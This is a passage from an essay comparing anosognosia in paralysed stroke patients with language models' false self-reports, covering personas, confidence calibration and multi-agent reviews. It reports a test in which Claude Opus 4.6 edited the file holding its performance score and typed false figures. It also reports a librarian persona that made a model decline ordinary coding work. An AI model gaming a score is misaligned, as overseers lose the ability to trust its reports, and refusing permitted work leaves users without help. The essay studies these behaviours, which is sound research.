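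## What a felt body contributes, and what models lack without one

Preston and Newport's volunteers could follow their own movements by watching a cursor and by feeling their arm. Berti's patient can likewise see her left arm lying still, and she ought to feel that it hasn't moved. An explanation of her answer has to include why neither sight nor feeling corrects it. A language model has no arm to see or feel, so its false reports may not need that kind of explanation.

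### How an intention can feel like a movement

People may become aware of moving before they feel the movement, as Berti, Garbarini and Pia (2015) explain in *Action Generation, Intention, and Agency in Motor and Body Awareness Deficits*. In 1983, Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to judge when they had begun a voluntary movement. People placed the moment 50 to 80 milliseconds too early, before any feedback from the movement could have reached the brain. Such judgements are an imperfect record of when an experience occurred, but they suggest that the experience of moving comes from the brain's prediction of the movement. Feedback from the limb then confirms or contradicts that prediction.

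If so, the patient's experience of raising her arm begins normally, and the abnormality is that it continues even though the arm doesn't move.

Some amputees can move a phantom limb at will, so they also feel movement that isn't happening. Yet they know the limb is gone. An illusory movement therefore doesn't produce a false belief by itself, and something else must prevent a patient with anosognosia from discounting the feeling.

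The neurologist Kenneth Heilman proposed nearly the opposite explanation, that brain damage prevents the patient from forming an intention to move. Her brain then predicts no movement, so she isn't surprised when her arm stays still. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou review the evidence in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*. Squeezing something with one hand normally tenses the chest muscles on both sides, but one patient with anosognosia tensed neither side when researchers asked him to squeeze with his weak hand. However, he could apparently squeeze a little with that hand, so he may not have been a clear case. Other patients with anosognosia did tense muscles on the paralysed side when they tried to use the arm. Heilman's account also doesn't easily explain why someone who never intended to move would insist that she had moved.

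### Evidence that patients still plan the movement

Berti, Bottini and colleagues (2005), in *Shared cortical anatomy for motor awareness and motor control*, mapped the brain damage of patients with left-sided paralysis. Patients who denied their paralysis tended to have damage in premotor areas 6 and 44, which help program movements, and in the main motor and sensory areas. Formica, De Salvo and colleagues (2022), in *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, reported that damage overlapped in the upper premotor cortex in 94% of the patients who had both anosognosia and neglect.

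Patients may still be able to plan movements despite this damage, because it usually spares the supplementary motor area, which also helps to plan them. Berti told Blakeslee that denial seems to arise because this area still works. The lesion maps show that part of the planning network survives, but not what it does. Formica and colleagues describe more direct evidence from a brain-imaging study, in which patients with anosognosia activated their surviving motor regions more than aware patients did during a movement task.

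Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008), in *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, tested whether the intention to move affects what patients report. They showed eight patients, four with anosognosia and four without, a realistic rubber hand that the patients took for their own paralysed left hand. The researchers told them to move the hand, to expect an experimenter to move it, or to expect no movement. Sometimes the rubber hand then stayed still, and the researchers asked, "Did your left hand move?"

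The patients with anosognosia were more likely to say that the motionless hand had moved if they had meant to move it. When they expected the experimenter to move it, they had no trouble reporting that it had stayed still. The aware patients didn't claim movement in either case. So the unaware patients could see the hand and notice when an expected movement didn't happen, which makes neglect or general confusion a poor explanation. But each group had only four patients, and by chance alone, all four unaware patients would score higher than all four aware patients about once in 70 experiments.

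Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues (2012), in *'Moving' a paralysed hand*, looked for an effect that didn't depend on what patients said. When people draw straight lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines tend to bulge into ovals. The researchers blindfolded participants and had them draw vertical lines with the right hand for 12 seconds at a time. In some trials, participants were also asked to draw circles with the left hand, and in others only to imagine the circles.

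| | Number of people | Lines became more oval when asked to draw circles with the left hand |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 10 | Yes |
| Paralysed, with anosognosia | 3 | Yes, in each patient |
| Paralysed and aware of it | 5 | No |
| Able to move the left hand but tending not to use it | 2 | No |

The effect in the patients with anosognosia was about as large as in healthy people, although their left hands did not move. They rated the left hand's circles at 3, 4 and 4 out of 4. Imagining the circles had no reliable effect in any group, so the patients were doing more than picturing a movement. A later experiment found a similar effect on timing. The healthy hand slowed down when the paralysed hand was supposed to reach for a difficult target.

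These patients really do try to move, so their claims are more than talk. But the drawing experiment can't show whether the attempt produces the belief or results from it. The aware patients knew that the hand was paralysed and may not have tried to move it. In a 2009 experiment by Jenkinson and colleagues, aware and unaware patients were equally good at predicting how they would grasp a handle with the paralysed hand, so both groups could represent such movements. The rubber-hand experiment is better evidence that intention affects the report, because the same patients answered differently depending on what they had intended to do.

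Garbarini and colleagues' patients also give reason to doubt that the false experience persists because sensation is missing. Two of the three with anosognosia had no detectable loss of position sense, while three of the five aware patients had at least some. Vocat and colleagues had found that this loss best accounted for anosognosia in the first days after a stroke, but Garbarini and colleagues tested their unaware patients one to two months after it. By then, many people who were unaware only because they lacked sensation may have worked out that they were paralysed. In those who remain unaware, the signal from the arm may arrive without correcting the belief.

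Illusory movement also explains only some cases. According to Langer and Bogousslavsky, about a third of patients claim to have moved when asked to use the paralysed arm alone, and about half do when the task requires both arms.

### Limbs that patients disown

Some people with right-hemisphere damage deny that their left arm or leg is theirs and may insist that it belongs to somebody else. Neurologists call this somatoparaphrenia. Langer and Bogousslavsky describe a woman who said that her paralysed limbs looked like hers but didn't feel like hers, and that she chose to believe the feeling. Her false belief agreed with what she felt and contradicted what she saw.

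Patients who are unaware that a limb is paralysed often disown it too, but either can happen without the other. *What is Mine?* (Invernizzi, Gandola and colleagues, 2013) describes five patients who disowned a limb but knew it was paralysed. Their damage was mainly deep in the brain and spared most of the regions that Berti and colleagues had linked to anosognosia in 2005. In *Motor Versus Body Awareness*, Moro, Pernigo and Tsakiris also found that disownership went with deeper damage. They suggest that these deeper structures support the basic feeling of owning and controlling a limb, while up-to-date knowledge of what it can do may also depend on inferences made in the cortex. On this view, feeling the body is only part of how people know their abilities.

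The reverse mistake also occurs. Garbarini and Pia (2013), in *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors*, describe patients who took the examiner's left hand for their own whenever it lay beside their left arm. They normally knew they were paralysed. But when the examiner's hand drew circles in that position, the lines they were drawing with their right hand became oval, and they said they had drawn the circles. One explained, "I performed the movement with the power of my thought". When the examiner's hand was opposite them, they recognised it as the examiner's.

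This resembles the experiment in which Lindsey planted a word in a model's reply and altered its earlier activations so that it accepted the word as one it had intended. But the patients first took the hand for theirs and then claimed its movement, whereas the model was first given something like an intention and then claimed the word. The patients' mistake also depended on where the hand lay relative to their body, and a chatbot's words have no such position.

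### What a model has instead

A language model's internal states can carry information about uncertainty. Nakkiran and colleagues showed that before some models write an answer, they already contain information about how their answers will be distributed. Cacioli found that a model's confidence partly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In principle, such a signal could partly substitute for sensation by stopping a model from claiming certainty when it is likely to be wrong.

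A healthy arm supplies information about its position whether or not anybody asks, and that information normally overrides a mistaken belief that the arm has moved. To play the same part, a language model's information about its abilities would have to persist while the model works and normally correct what the model says. Nobody has shown that a model has such a signal. Even when Lindsey injected a strong foreign pattern, the model rarely mentioned it unless the question specified what to look for.

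The comparison can be made without settling whether a model feels anything. GG's brain used feedback to adjust his reaching without his noticing any error, so feedback can guide behaviour without being felt. The explanation of a false report depends on whether contrary information exists and whether it normally changes the report.

The patient's answer is puzzling because she has evidence against it. A model that overestimates its chance of solving a programming problem may have no such evidence and may only have learned a poor estimate. Calling the model "in denial" suggests that it contains a correct assessment that something is suppressing, and researchers would first have to find that assessment. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a suppressed signal of an injected concept, but that is not a signal of poor ability.

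A closer match for the patient is a model that runs its program, receives an error message and still reports success. The model has evidence of the failure, though reading a message is more like seeing a motionless arm than feeling one. Its report may follow its plan, as the patient's follows her intention. Researchers could test this with a version of the rubber-hand experiment, giving a model the same record of a failed step, sometimes as its own attempt and sometimes as another program's. If the model overlooked the failure more often when the attempt was presented as its own, its earlier plan would probably be influencing the report. Such a result is plausible because the models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested were more confident in answers presented as their own, but those experiments involved no failed actions.

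### Controlling a body without feeling it

Some models now control robot bodies. Google DeepMind has built the Gemini Robotics family of models for this purpose, and general-purpose language models can direct robots too.

Robots commonly have sensors in their joints, and their control software acts as a comparator in the engineering sense, checking the measured position against the commanded one many times a second. But the model directing the robot may receive little of this information. If a motor jams, the control software can register the error while the model gets only a camera image or a message confirming that the command was sent. A robot's success at a task also doesn't show whether the model can detect the robot's failures.

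People's sense that a body part is their own is connected to moving it. *Are Movements Necessary for the Sense of Body Ownership?* (2015) tested paralysed patients who had normal sensation, using an illusion in which people come to feel that a visible rubber hand is theirs. The illusion was stronger for the patients' paralysed hands than for healthy people's hands. The researchers think this is because a hand that never moves gradually feels less like one's own. A robot's controller doesn't need to feel that an arm is its own, and engineers can connect it to a different arm by changing the software.

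A robot could still make the comparison with paralysis much closer. Researchers could disable one of its arms, leave the joint sensors working and ask the model whether the arm had moved. If the model answered yes after sending a command, but correctly answered no when it expected somebody else to move the arm, its answers would match the pattern Fotopoulou and colleagues found in patients. This would show that its commands were overriding feedback, but not that it had felt the arm move.

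### Unawareness where no limb is involved

A defender of the comparison can reply that anosognosia doesn't always involve a limb, since patients can also be unaware of blindness, aphasia or severe memory loss. Langer and Bogousslavsky cite Seneca's account, from about 2,000 years ago, of a woman who had gone blind and kept asking to be taken out because the house was dark. On this view, a model's lack of a body doesn't rule out a useful comparison.

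This reply is largely right, and memory loss supports it best. People learn that their memory is poor partly by remembering times when it failed, so severe amnesia also removes the evidence that they have it. A language model with fixed weights similarly keeps no record of its failures in earlier conversations, unless other software saves one and puts it in the model's context. People with aphasia can also be unaware of it, because a speaker who no longer understands speech well may not hear her own mistakes. Blindness is less similar to a model's situation because, although it involves no limb, it does involve the loss of a sense.

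One theory of anosognosia, which fits these cases particularly well, holds that people don't directly perceive a loss of sensation and have to infer it from observing themselves. The theory was meant to explain unawareness of paralysis, but it can apply without a felt body. A model that can't directly detect gaps in its abilities would also have to infer them from its results.

Brain evidence suggests that bodily and non-bodily anosognosia partly overlap. An analysis of 267 lesions identified the regions that are connected to each damaged spot in a healthy brain. Unawareness of weakness and unawareness of blindness involved distinct networks: the insula and supplementary motor area were part of the network for weakness, and visual areas were part of the one for blindness. Both conditions also involved a network connected to the hippocampus, which is important for memory.

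Even unawareness of paralysis does not depend entirely on the felt limb. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou point out that a fault in monitoring movement might explain why a patient thinks she has just moved, but not why she remains unaware of her paralysis after trying to get out of bed and falling. She must also fail to learn from what has happened to her, as an amnesic patient does.

The lack of a felt body undermines only some inferences from patients to models. We can't infer from the paralysed patient that a model's false report of success comes from an illusory experience of succeeding, or that there is a bodily signal to contradict the report. But memory loss also shows that a deficit can keep a person from noticing the evidence of it, and that the person may deny the deficit when asked directly. Neither point depends on a felt body, so both are still reasonable to test for in a model. The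 comparison with memory loss still has the other difficulties, since the amnesic patient once had a memory that worked and lost it through damage.

### Anosodiaphoria and the orchestration study

Anosodiaphoria raises a different problem because it concerns how much a known deficit matters to the patient. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, by the psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui, applies the term to teams of AI agents. Fukui planted four contradictions in each of four long documents. In a software agreement, for example, one clause sent all disputes to arbitration in Singapore, while another sent some of them to a court in Tokyo. Either one agent reviewed the whole document, or five workers reviewed different sections and the system combined their reviews into one report.

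Each model did 40 team reviews of documents with contradictions and 24 of clean versions. Another model, which had the answer key, checked whether the reports identified each contradiction.

| | Missed by one agent | Missed by a team | False alarms by a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.6% | 94.4% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.4% | 97.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.8% | 94.4% | 4.2% |
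| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.5% | 86.2% | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extended reasoning | 23.1% | 73.8% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 98.8% | 3.1% |
| Grok-4 | 21.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.6% | 98.1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.6% | 100% | 0% |

Most of this needs no clinical term. A worker that sees only one of two conflicting clauses can't be expected to find the conflict. Fukui initially gave the workers section labels that didn't match the documents, but correcting them for two documents made little difference. Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning still found 87.5% of the contradictions alone and 15% in a team.

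The evidence for anosodiaphoria comes from individual runs. Fukui asked every agent about its state twice per run, on a channel separate from its work. In one run, agents using Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning reviewed the software agreement, and their final report flagged none of the four contradictions. Yet one agent had written privately that the contract was "mutual on the surface and ran one direction underneath", and had listed several sections that together showed this. In their closing remarks, the agents praised the finished work and repeatedly returned to whether the group had been fair to an absent colleague called Emma. Fukui concludes that the agents had recognised the fault but gave it no weight.

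However, the private notes don't clearly show that the agents had recognised the contradictions. They describe a contract that consistently favours one side, and an agent could notice that without noticing that two of the clauses can't both apply. It's also unclear how common such runs are. Fukui tried using a model to pick out reports that gave false reassurance, but at best only about half of its picks were correct.

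The distinction is also less sharp in the clinic. Fukui treats anosognosia as a failure of perception and anosodiaphoria as a failure of concern, but Simioni and colleagues place anosodiaphoria at the mild end of a range that runs to severe unawareness.

### What "lack of concern" could mean for a model

A patient's indifference is informative because the patient can be concerned about other things. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou report that patients with anosognosia have an apparently normal range of emotions but tend to direct them at things other than their paralysis. The Opus 4.7 run looks similar, since its output expresses worry about Emma but doesn't mention the contract. But a model writing as a member of a team could produce that text without feeling anything. If we don't know that a system ever feels concern, we can't infer anything about its feelings from its failure to show concern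 about one problem.

The term can still be meaningful if we say a system is concerned about a problem to the extent that recognising it changes the system's behaviour, such as by making it stop work, check again or warn the user. Some of Fukui's results fit this definition. Later Claude models generally missed fewer contradictions in teams but also raised more false alarms, which Fukui interprets as needing less evidence before reporting a problem. Calling these models "more concerned" would only add a suggestion of feeling to that description.

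Anosodiaphoria, in anything like Babinski's sense, would also require the problem the model recognises to be its own. Barkan and colleagues' contractor experiment comes close to testing this. A model that took a job it expected to fail at would have recognised the problem without acting on it, but the models' decisions mostly followed from their estimates of success.

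## Who is being assessed: one patient or a model speaking through personas

When Berti's patient says she can raise her left arm, Berti knows whose arm to watch. A language model also outputs sentences with "I", such as "I can fix this bug", but it is less clear what an evaluator should watch to check whether they are true.

### What a model's "I" could refer to

The "I" could refer to the weights, which hold whatever the model learned in training. But the weights produce output only when prompted, and their results depend on the prompt, so their ability would have to mean something like the best success rate anyone can get from them.

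It could also refer to one conversation, meaning the weights plus the text so far. A conversation may contain a useful document or a misleading hint, so the same weights can succeed in one conversation and fail in another. Companies spread requests over many servers, so different machines may compute successive replies in the same conversation.

"I" could also refer to the assistant, the character that post-training produces, with a name and a manner, or to the whole product, which may add web search, a place to run programs and a memory of earlier conversations. For example, "I can look up today's weather" is true of many products but false of the weights alone.

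Some statements fit only one of these. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an account of AI assistants from Anthropic, mentions a Claude model that was running a vending machine business and told a customer it would deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Neither weights nor a product could do that, but a human shopkeeper could, and the model was apparently writing a shopkeeper's lines. Variengien's models, which named their family but not their version, may be a milder case, since a character called Claude can be right about its name without any information about which weights produce it.

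### How a persona forms

People wrote most of the text that a base model learns to continue. To predict the next line of a politician's speech or an argument on a web forum, the model has to learn what such people know and want, and how they talk. Pretraining therefore teaches it many characters, none of which is the model's own.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds applied this idea to chatbots in *Role play with large language models* (2023), proposing that we understand a chatbot's replies as the lines of a character it is playing. In a game of twenty questions, for example, the chatbot says it has thought of an object, but it need not have settled on one. When the user gives up, it names something that fits its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. On their account, the model doesn't commit to a single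 character either. Many characters are compatible with the conversation at any point, and each new sentence rules some out.

Post-training then favours one character, the assistant in a dialogue with a user. According to Marks and colleagues, when trainers reward a reply, the network in effect learns what sort of character would give it and becomes more likely to write the assistant as that character. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code also began to express a desire to harm people, but did not when the training prompts asked for insecure code. A programmer who adds security holes unasked is probably malicious, whereas one who adds them on request may just be helpful.

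The network generates the character's self-descriptions the same way it generates the character's other lines. When a user asks whether the assistant is good at chess, the network computes what this assistant would reply. The reply can draw on accurate information if training supplied any, but the process doesn't guarantee that it will.

A description of a model's behaviour can even come before the behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it used German, although they had never shown it an example of Pangolin doing so. The patient formed beliefs about her abilities after she acquired them, whereas a model can acquire the belief first and then act it out. But this model could already write German, and no description would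 have taught it a language missing from its training text.

Companies also train models directly on how to describe themselves. A model may deny having inner states because its developers trained it to, which complicates introspection experiments such as Shiller's. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* mentions an experiment in which models rated descriptions of themselves. GPT-5.2 gave higher ratings to descriptions of a mechanical process or tool, while Claude models gave higher ratings to descriptions of an agent with coherent intentions. Both families are large networks trained on text, so this difference probably reflects their developers' choices more than any difference in what the models are.

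### The assistant persona inside the network

Researchers can now measure how closely a model is keeping to its usual assistant persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, such as engineer and ghost. The models answered 240 questions in each role under five prompts, and the researchers averaged the activations for each role. They then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most.

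In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default assistant lay almost at the consultants' end. When Lu and colleagues pushed a base model's activations towards that end, the base model also described its job more often as that of a therapist or consultant. So post-training seems to have selected a region that pretraining had already formed.

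Moving a model along this axis changes what it says about itself. Lu and colleagues told Qwen3 32B to act as a debugger and asked for its name. It normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant end of the axis, without changing its weights, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

Models also move along the axis without anyone changing their activations. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to the assistant's end when the topic was programming or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the reply fell on the axis, so the position depended more on what the user had just written than on where the model had been before.

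Messages that pressed a model to reflect on its own processes were among those that caused drift, so an evaluator who interviews a model about itself may change which character is answering. These messages were fairly provocative, however. One accused the model of "performing" a routine about being constrained by its training. Technical questions and well-defined tasks kept the models from drifting, so asking for the chance of fixing a particular bug is probably safer than a long interview about what it is like to be a machine. Language may also matter, judging by the title of *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026).

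### What changes when the persona changes

A persona can change a model's confidence without changing its ability. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o multiple-choice science questions in sets of ten, telling each model to answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. In a separate prompt, they asked each model how many of the ten it would get right. The models gave higher estimates as experts and lower ones as laymen, but their accuracy stayed about the same.

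If the models had also answered like a layman, they would have got more questions wrong and their low estimate would have been reasonable. Instead, they answered about as well as they do without the persona. Xu and colleagues conclude that answering and estimating confidence involve different processes, which prompts affect differently.

The form of the question can matter a great deal even without a persona. In another test, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 questions from each of two factual question sets. They either asked for an answer and a confidence level in the same prompt, or asked for the confidence level first and the answer in a separate prompt.

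| GPT-4o | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easier set, asked together | 77% | 74% |
| Easier set, asked separately | 75% | 74% |
| Harder set, asked together | 87% | 31% |
| Harder set, asked separately | 25% | 36% |

On the harder questions, changing the procedure moved GPT-4o's confidence by 62 points but its accuracy by only five. GPT-4o would seem wildly overconfident from the first procedure alone and slightly underconfident from the second alone.

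These models are old by now, but *Reasoning Shift* (2026) finds a related effect in models that reason at length, which gave the same reasoning different confidence depending on the surrounding context. Smaller changes seem to matter less. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), stated confidence stayed fairly stable when researchers reworded the request for it, though less so in small models.

A persona can also change performance. Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, gave two models 12 programming tasks, five times each, under four system prompts. One prompt contained no persona. The others contained biographies of a thorough engineer, a minimalist engineer and a research librarian called Linnea, whose biography included nothing about how to handle programming requests. The scores are the average share of test cases that the programs passed:

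| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 92.2% | 96.8% |
| Thorough engineer | 86.9% | 95.7% |
| Minimalist engineer | 89.7% | 96.0% |
| Research librarian | 67.1% | 94.5% |

When Opus played the librarian, 55 of its 60 replies included a disclaimer such as "I'm a research librarian, not a software developer". Twelve replies contained no code. If those 12 scored zero, the other 48 averaged about 84%, so most of the drop came from the replies without code. GPT-5.5 gave no such disclaimers and wrote the code. Salomon and colleagues had intended the librarian as a control and noticed this behaviour only afterwards, so the result needs repeating.

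The disclaimer was true of Linnea as a character, but the same weights pass 92% of the tests when the prompt doesn't mention a librarian. It was also partly true of the conversation, because a model playing a character who isn't a programmer tends not to program. A patient with anosognosia instead claims an ability she has lost, and her claim doesn't make her able to move the arm.

An expert persona also doesn't reliably make a model more expert. No persona raised either model's score in this experiment, though the scores were already so high that they had little room to improve. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tried 38 expert roles on 1,140 questions and found only small overall differences in quality but large changes in style. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, found that personas gave answers more expert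 depth but lowered strict instruction-following by 17 to 30 points in all eight models. An evaluator therefore can't check a forecast made under one persona against work done under another.

It would also help to know whether a persona changes what the network represents or only what it writes. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied this for facts about the world in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, and used linear probes to measure whether the network represented such claims as true. A prompt alone made Llama 3.3 70B adopt each figure's identity every time, but it had little effect on the network's representation of truth.

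Training a persona into the weights could have a deeper effect. Training on 300 answers in character raised the characters' mistaken beliefs by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. A more elaborate method, which also trained the model on the character's descriptions of itself, raised them by 0.12. When asked "Are you sure?", the model defended the mistaken claims 14% of the time after the simpler training and 62% after the more elaborate one.

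If self-assessment works the same way, the prompt "you are a world expert" would raise the model's stated confidence without changing any internal representation of its chances of success. The default assistant persona comes from much longer training, so its overconfidence might extend to that representation. This is a guess, because Sturgeon and colleagues didn't test beliefs about ability.

### Whether there is a subject to assess

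*Missing the Subject*, a philosophy manuscript, argues that language models can't introspect because there is no subject to do it. Introspection takes time, so the subject who reports a state must be the same one who was in it. The manuscript follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in holding that a person continues to exist through the right causal links between psychological states, such as memories and lasting beliefs. It also follows the philosopher Jonathan Birch in holding that a chatbot has no such links, because each step of a conversation is processed separately and only the transcript connects the steps.

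The manuscript compares the assistant to a fictional character who keeps a diary. The diary may be full of self-examination, but the character doesn't exist and so can't examine anything. The character's real author can write the diary without introspecting.

A further argument would apply even if a subject existed for just a moment. I may be wrong about whether I am hungry or bored, but I can't sensibly ask whether the person who feels this is me. When a model works out its temperature setting from its own text, however, it does make sense to question whether that setting is its own, because the same text would support the same conclusion about any other model that had written it.

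The claim that only the transcript links a model's answers is too strong. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, stored activations carried traces of an injected concept into later answers, even though the transcript was the same. A company could break this link by deleting the activations between messages and recomputing everything from the text, but the weights would still carry the same knowledge and tendencies from one step to the next. These links provide more continuity than a diary would, though whether they amount to Parfit's kind of continuity is open to dispute.

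Much self-assessment doesn't require introspection. A delivery company can give accurate arrival times even if a different clerk answers each call and none of them drives the van. Evaluators can likewise compare a model's forecasts with its results without settling whether it has a self. The objection has more force against calling a bad forecast anosognosia, because anosognosia is unawareness of one's *own* deficit and, according to the manuscript, the deficit belongs to no one.

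One reply is that the assistant persona can be the owner. Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing beliefs to the network but think it sensible to attribute them to the assistant, as we do to characters in a novel. They also argue that knowing the assistant's traits helps predict what the system will do in new situations. The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested that we might be talking to a "thread", a subject that lasts as long as the conversation. He also distinguishes a model that merely plays a role from one that has made the role real. The different depths of training in Sturgeon and colleagues' study suggest there may be many cases in between.

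Marks and colleagues describe an experiment that gives some support to the idea of a stable persona, because the assistant's preferences affected the text even during the user's turn. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message in which the user was tossing a coin. Heads meant that the assistant would get a harmless question about dice, and tails meant that it would have to help poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Its base model showed no such preference across many variants of the test.

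However, a character's estimates of its ability can be unsteady even when its preferences are steady. Lu and colleagues think that post-training ties models only loosely to the assistant persona, and Xu and colleagues changed a model's forecasts with a short instruction. The character also has no abilities apart from those of the network that writes it. Marks and colleagues illustrate this by comparing a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" to a novel in which a character gets a scientific fact wrong because the author doesn't know it.

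The trained persona is therefore stable enough to assess if the evaluator keeps the persona, weights, system prompt and tools fixed. The evaluator can then have this setup repeat the same forecast and the same task many times. The results can't be assumed to apply to other setups without checking.

### Patients who give more than one answer

The patient isn't quite the single, consistent speaker that the comparison assumes either. In a 2004 study, Anthony Marcel, Richard Tegnér and Ian Nimmo-Smith asked stroke patients how well they could currently do two-handed tasks, such as tying a knot, compared with normal. They also asked how well the examiner could do the same tasks in the patient's state. The two answers should match, but some patients with right-hemisphere damage gave themselves a higher rating than they gave the examiner.

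Other tests show similar splits. Beccherle and colleagues describe patients who accept that they have trouble moving a hand and yet say they can manage daily life without problems. Some know that their leg is weak but not that their arm is. In the errand choice test, patients look at pairs of drawings of everyday tasks, such as combing one's hair and folding a sheet of paper. The 73 people with brain damage who took it were as good as healthy people at judging how complex the tasks were, but 31% gave distorted answers when judging which task they would find easier in their current condition. Some patients did badly on this test but not on the questionnaire with drawings of two-handed tasks, and others did the reverse.

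Besharati and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness is in the eye of the observer*, tested the effect of viewpoint more directly. Patients with anosognosia showed more awareness of their own paralysis when asked to take someone else's point of view. In a second experiment, these patients judged the abilities of another person, who was posing as a patient. They were somewhat less accurate than patients without anosognosia, though the difference was not statistically significant, and changing the viewpoint no longer had an effect. Besharati and colleagues also linked difficulty with the third-person view to damage to specific frontal, temporal and parietal areas.

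The patients may know about the paralysis in some form that a first-person question doesn't bring out. But they could also be repeating what other people have told them. In one interview that Beccherle and colleagues describe, the examiner says that doctors have reported some paralysis and asks whether the patient accepts this. A polite patient might say yes without being convinced. Answers to Marcel and colleagues' question are harder to explain this way, because the examiner doesn't mention paralysis.

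Patients and models can both assess themselves differently without any change in ability. The patients' ratings changed with their viewpoint while the arm stayed paralysed, and the forecasts of Xu and colleagues' models changed with the persona while the models' accuracy stayed the same. So conflicting self-assessments from one system aren't enough to rule out the comparison.

The two cases still differ because the patient's answers all concern one body. Her arm won't move whichever viewpoint she takes, so if she denies the paralysis from one and admits it from the other, the denial is wrong. A model's personas can behave differently, as they did when Opus played a librarian, so their conflicting forecasts may both be correct.

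The patient's answers also share one history. She could use both hands until the stroke, which helps explain why she rates her ability too high rather than too low. Lost expertise doesn't explain why a model's expert persona overrates itself. The persona more likely does so because experts in the training text sound confident.

The third-person question also seems to help some patients recognize something true about themselves, whereas a new persona may change only how a model talks. If a layman persona lowers every forecast by 30 points, an overconfident model will look better calibrated, but its discrimination will stay the same. To show that a persona helps a model the way the third-person question helps these patients, researchers would have to find that it improves discrimination too.

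### One task, two estimates

Suppose a programmer asks the same weights to fix a bug, first telling the model that it is a careful assistant and then, in a new conversation, that it is a world expert. Before starting, it gives itself a 40% chance as the careful assistant and a 90% chance as the expert. The programmer then runs the task 100 times under each prompt, and tries other prompts and a version of the product that lets the model test its program. The following figures are invented:

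| What the estimate could be about | Actual success rate | Estimate of 40% (careful assistant) | Estimate of 90% (world expert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own conversation, under the same prompt | 60% under either prompt | 20 points too low | 30 points too high |
| The weights, with the best prompt anyone has found | 70% | 30 points too low | 20 points too high |
| The whole product, with tools | 85% | 45 points too low | 5 points too high |
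| A real world expert | 95% | Not applicable | 5 points too low |

If both estimates are about the weights, they describe the same success rate, so at least one must be wrong. This case is closest to the patient's. If each estimate is about its own conversation, both are wrong here, but both could have been right. For example, a careful assistant that often gave up, as the librarian did, might have succeeded only 40% of the time.

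If the expert persona's 90% refers to the character, it is a fair estimate of how well a real expert would do, and a programmer who takes it as a forecast of the model's performance is the one making the mistake. If it refers to the whole product, it is nearly right, but only for users whose version includes the tools.

The programmer can remove much of this uncertainty by asking a narrower question, such as how likely the untested program written in this conversation is to work. An answer of 90% is then 30 points too high, whatever "I" refers to. The programmer should also ask about many other bugs, some easy and some hard. If the careful assistant always says about 40% and the expert always says about 90%, the numbers only reflect how the two characters talk.

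## What a false self-report shows, in patients and in models

When a patient says she can move a paralysed arm, clinicians usually conclude that she isn't lying, that part of her brain may still register the paralysis, and that she may be fully aware of her other problems. They expect her to overrate her abilities, not underrate them, and some think the denial protects her from distress. Each of these conclusions depends on something about patients that may not be true of a language model, so they may not follow when a model misreports what it can do or has done.

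### Whether a false denial is a lie

To lie, a speaker must believe something other than what they say. Patients with anosognosia often act as if they believe what they say. Langer and Bogousslavsky cite the case of a woman with a paralysed left leg who suggested that her doctor step aside so that her leg wouldn't kick him. After he had confronted her repeatedly, she said, "Since you say you think I'm paralyzed I believe I am". When asked soon afterwards whether she really believed it, she said no. A woman who was hiding her paralysis would have had no reason to take back the admission.

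Patients also have little to gain from lying. *The epistemic innocence of motivated delusions* points out that people who don't acknowledge an impairment may be slow to seek treatment and have little motivation for rehabilitation.

Models can also make false statements about themselves without lying. The quantized models that Izawa and colleagues tested gave wrong answers about their precision, but nothing suggests that they were concealing the right ones. Patients' behavior lets clinicians draw the stronger conclusion that people with anosognosia are usually sincere, but the evidence about models is more mixed.

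Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a pre-release test of Claude Opus 4.6. The model was asked to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file that contained the score. Researchers examined its activations with the Jacobian lens, a technique that lists the words a model's activations make it more likely to produce, now or later. The list included "manipulation" as the model typed the false figures.

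That makes an innocent mistake unlikely, but it doesn't quite prove an intention to deceive. The lens lists words without showing how they are related, so "manipulation" could be part of a plan or just describe what the model was writing.

A model can also deny something out of trained habit, such as having thoughts, and the denial is then evidence of its training rather than its beliefs. A neurologist can usually rule out deception and need not consider this kind of training, but someone evaluating a model has to consider both.

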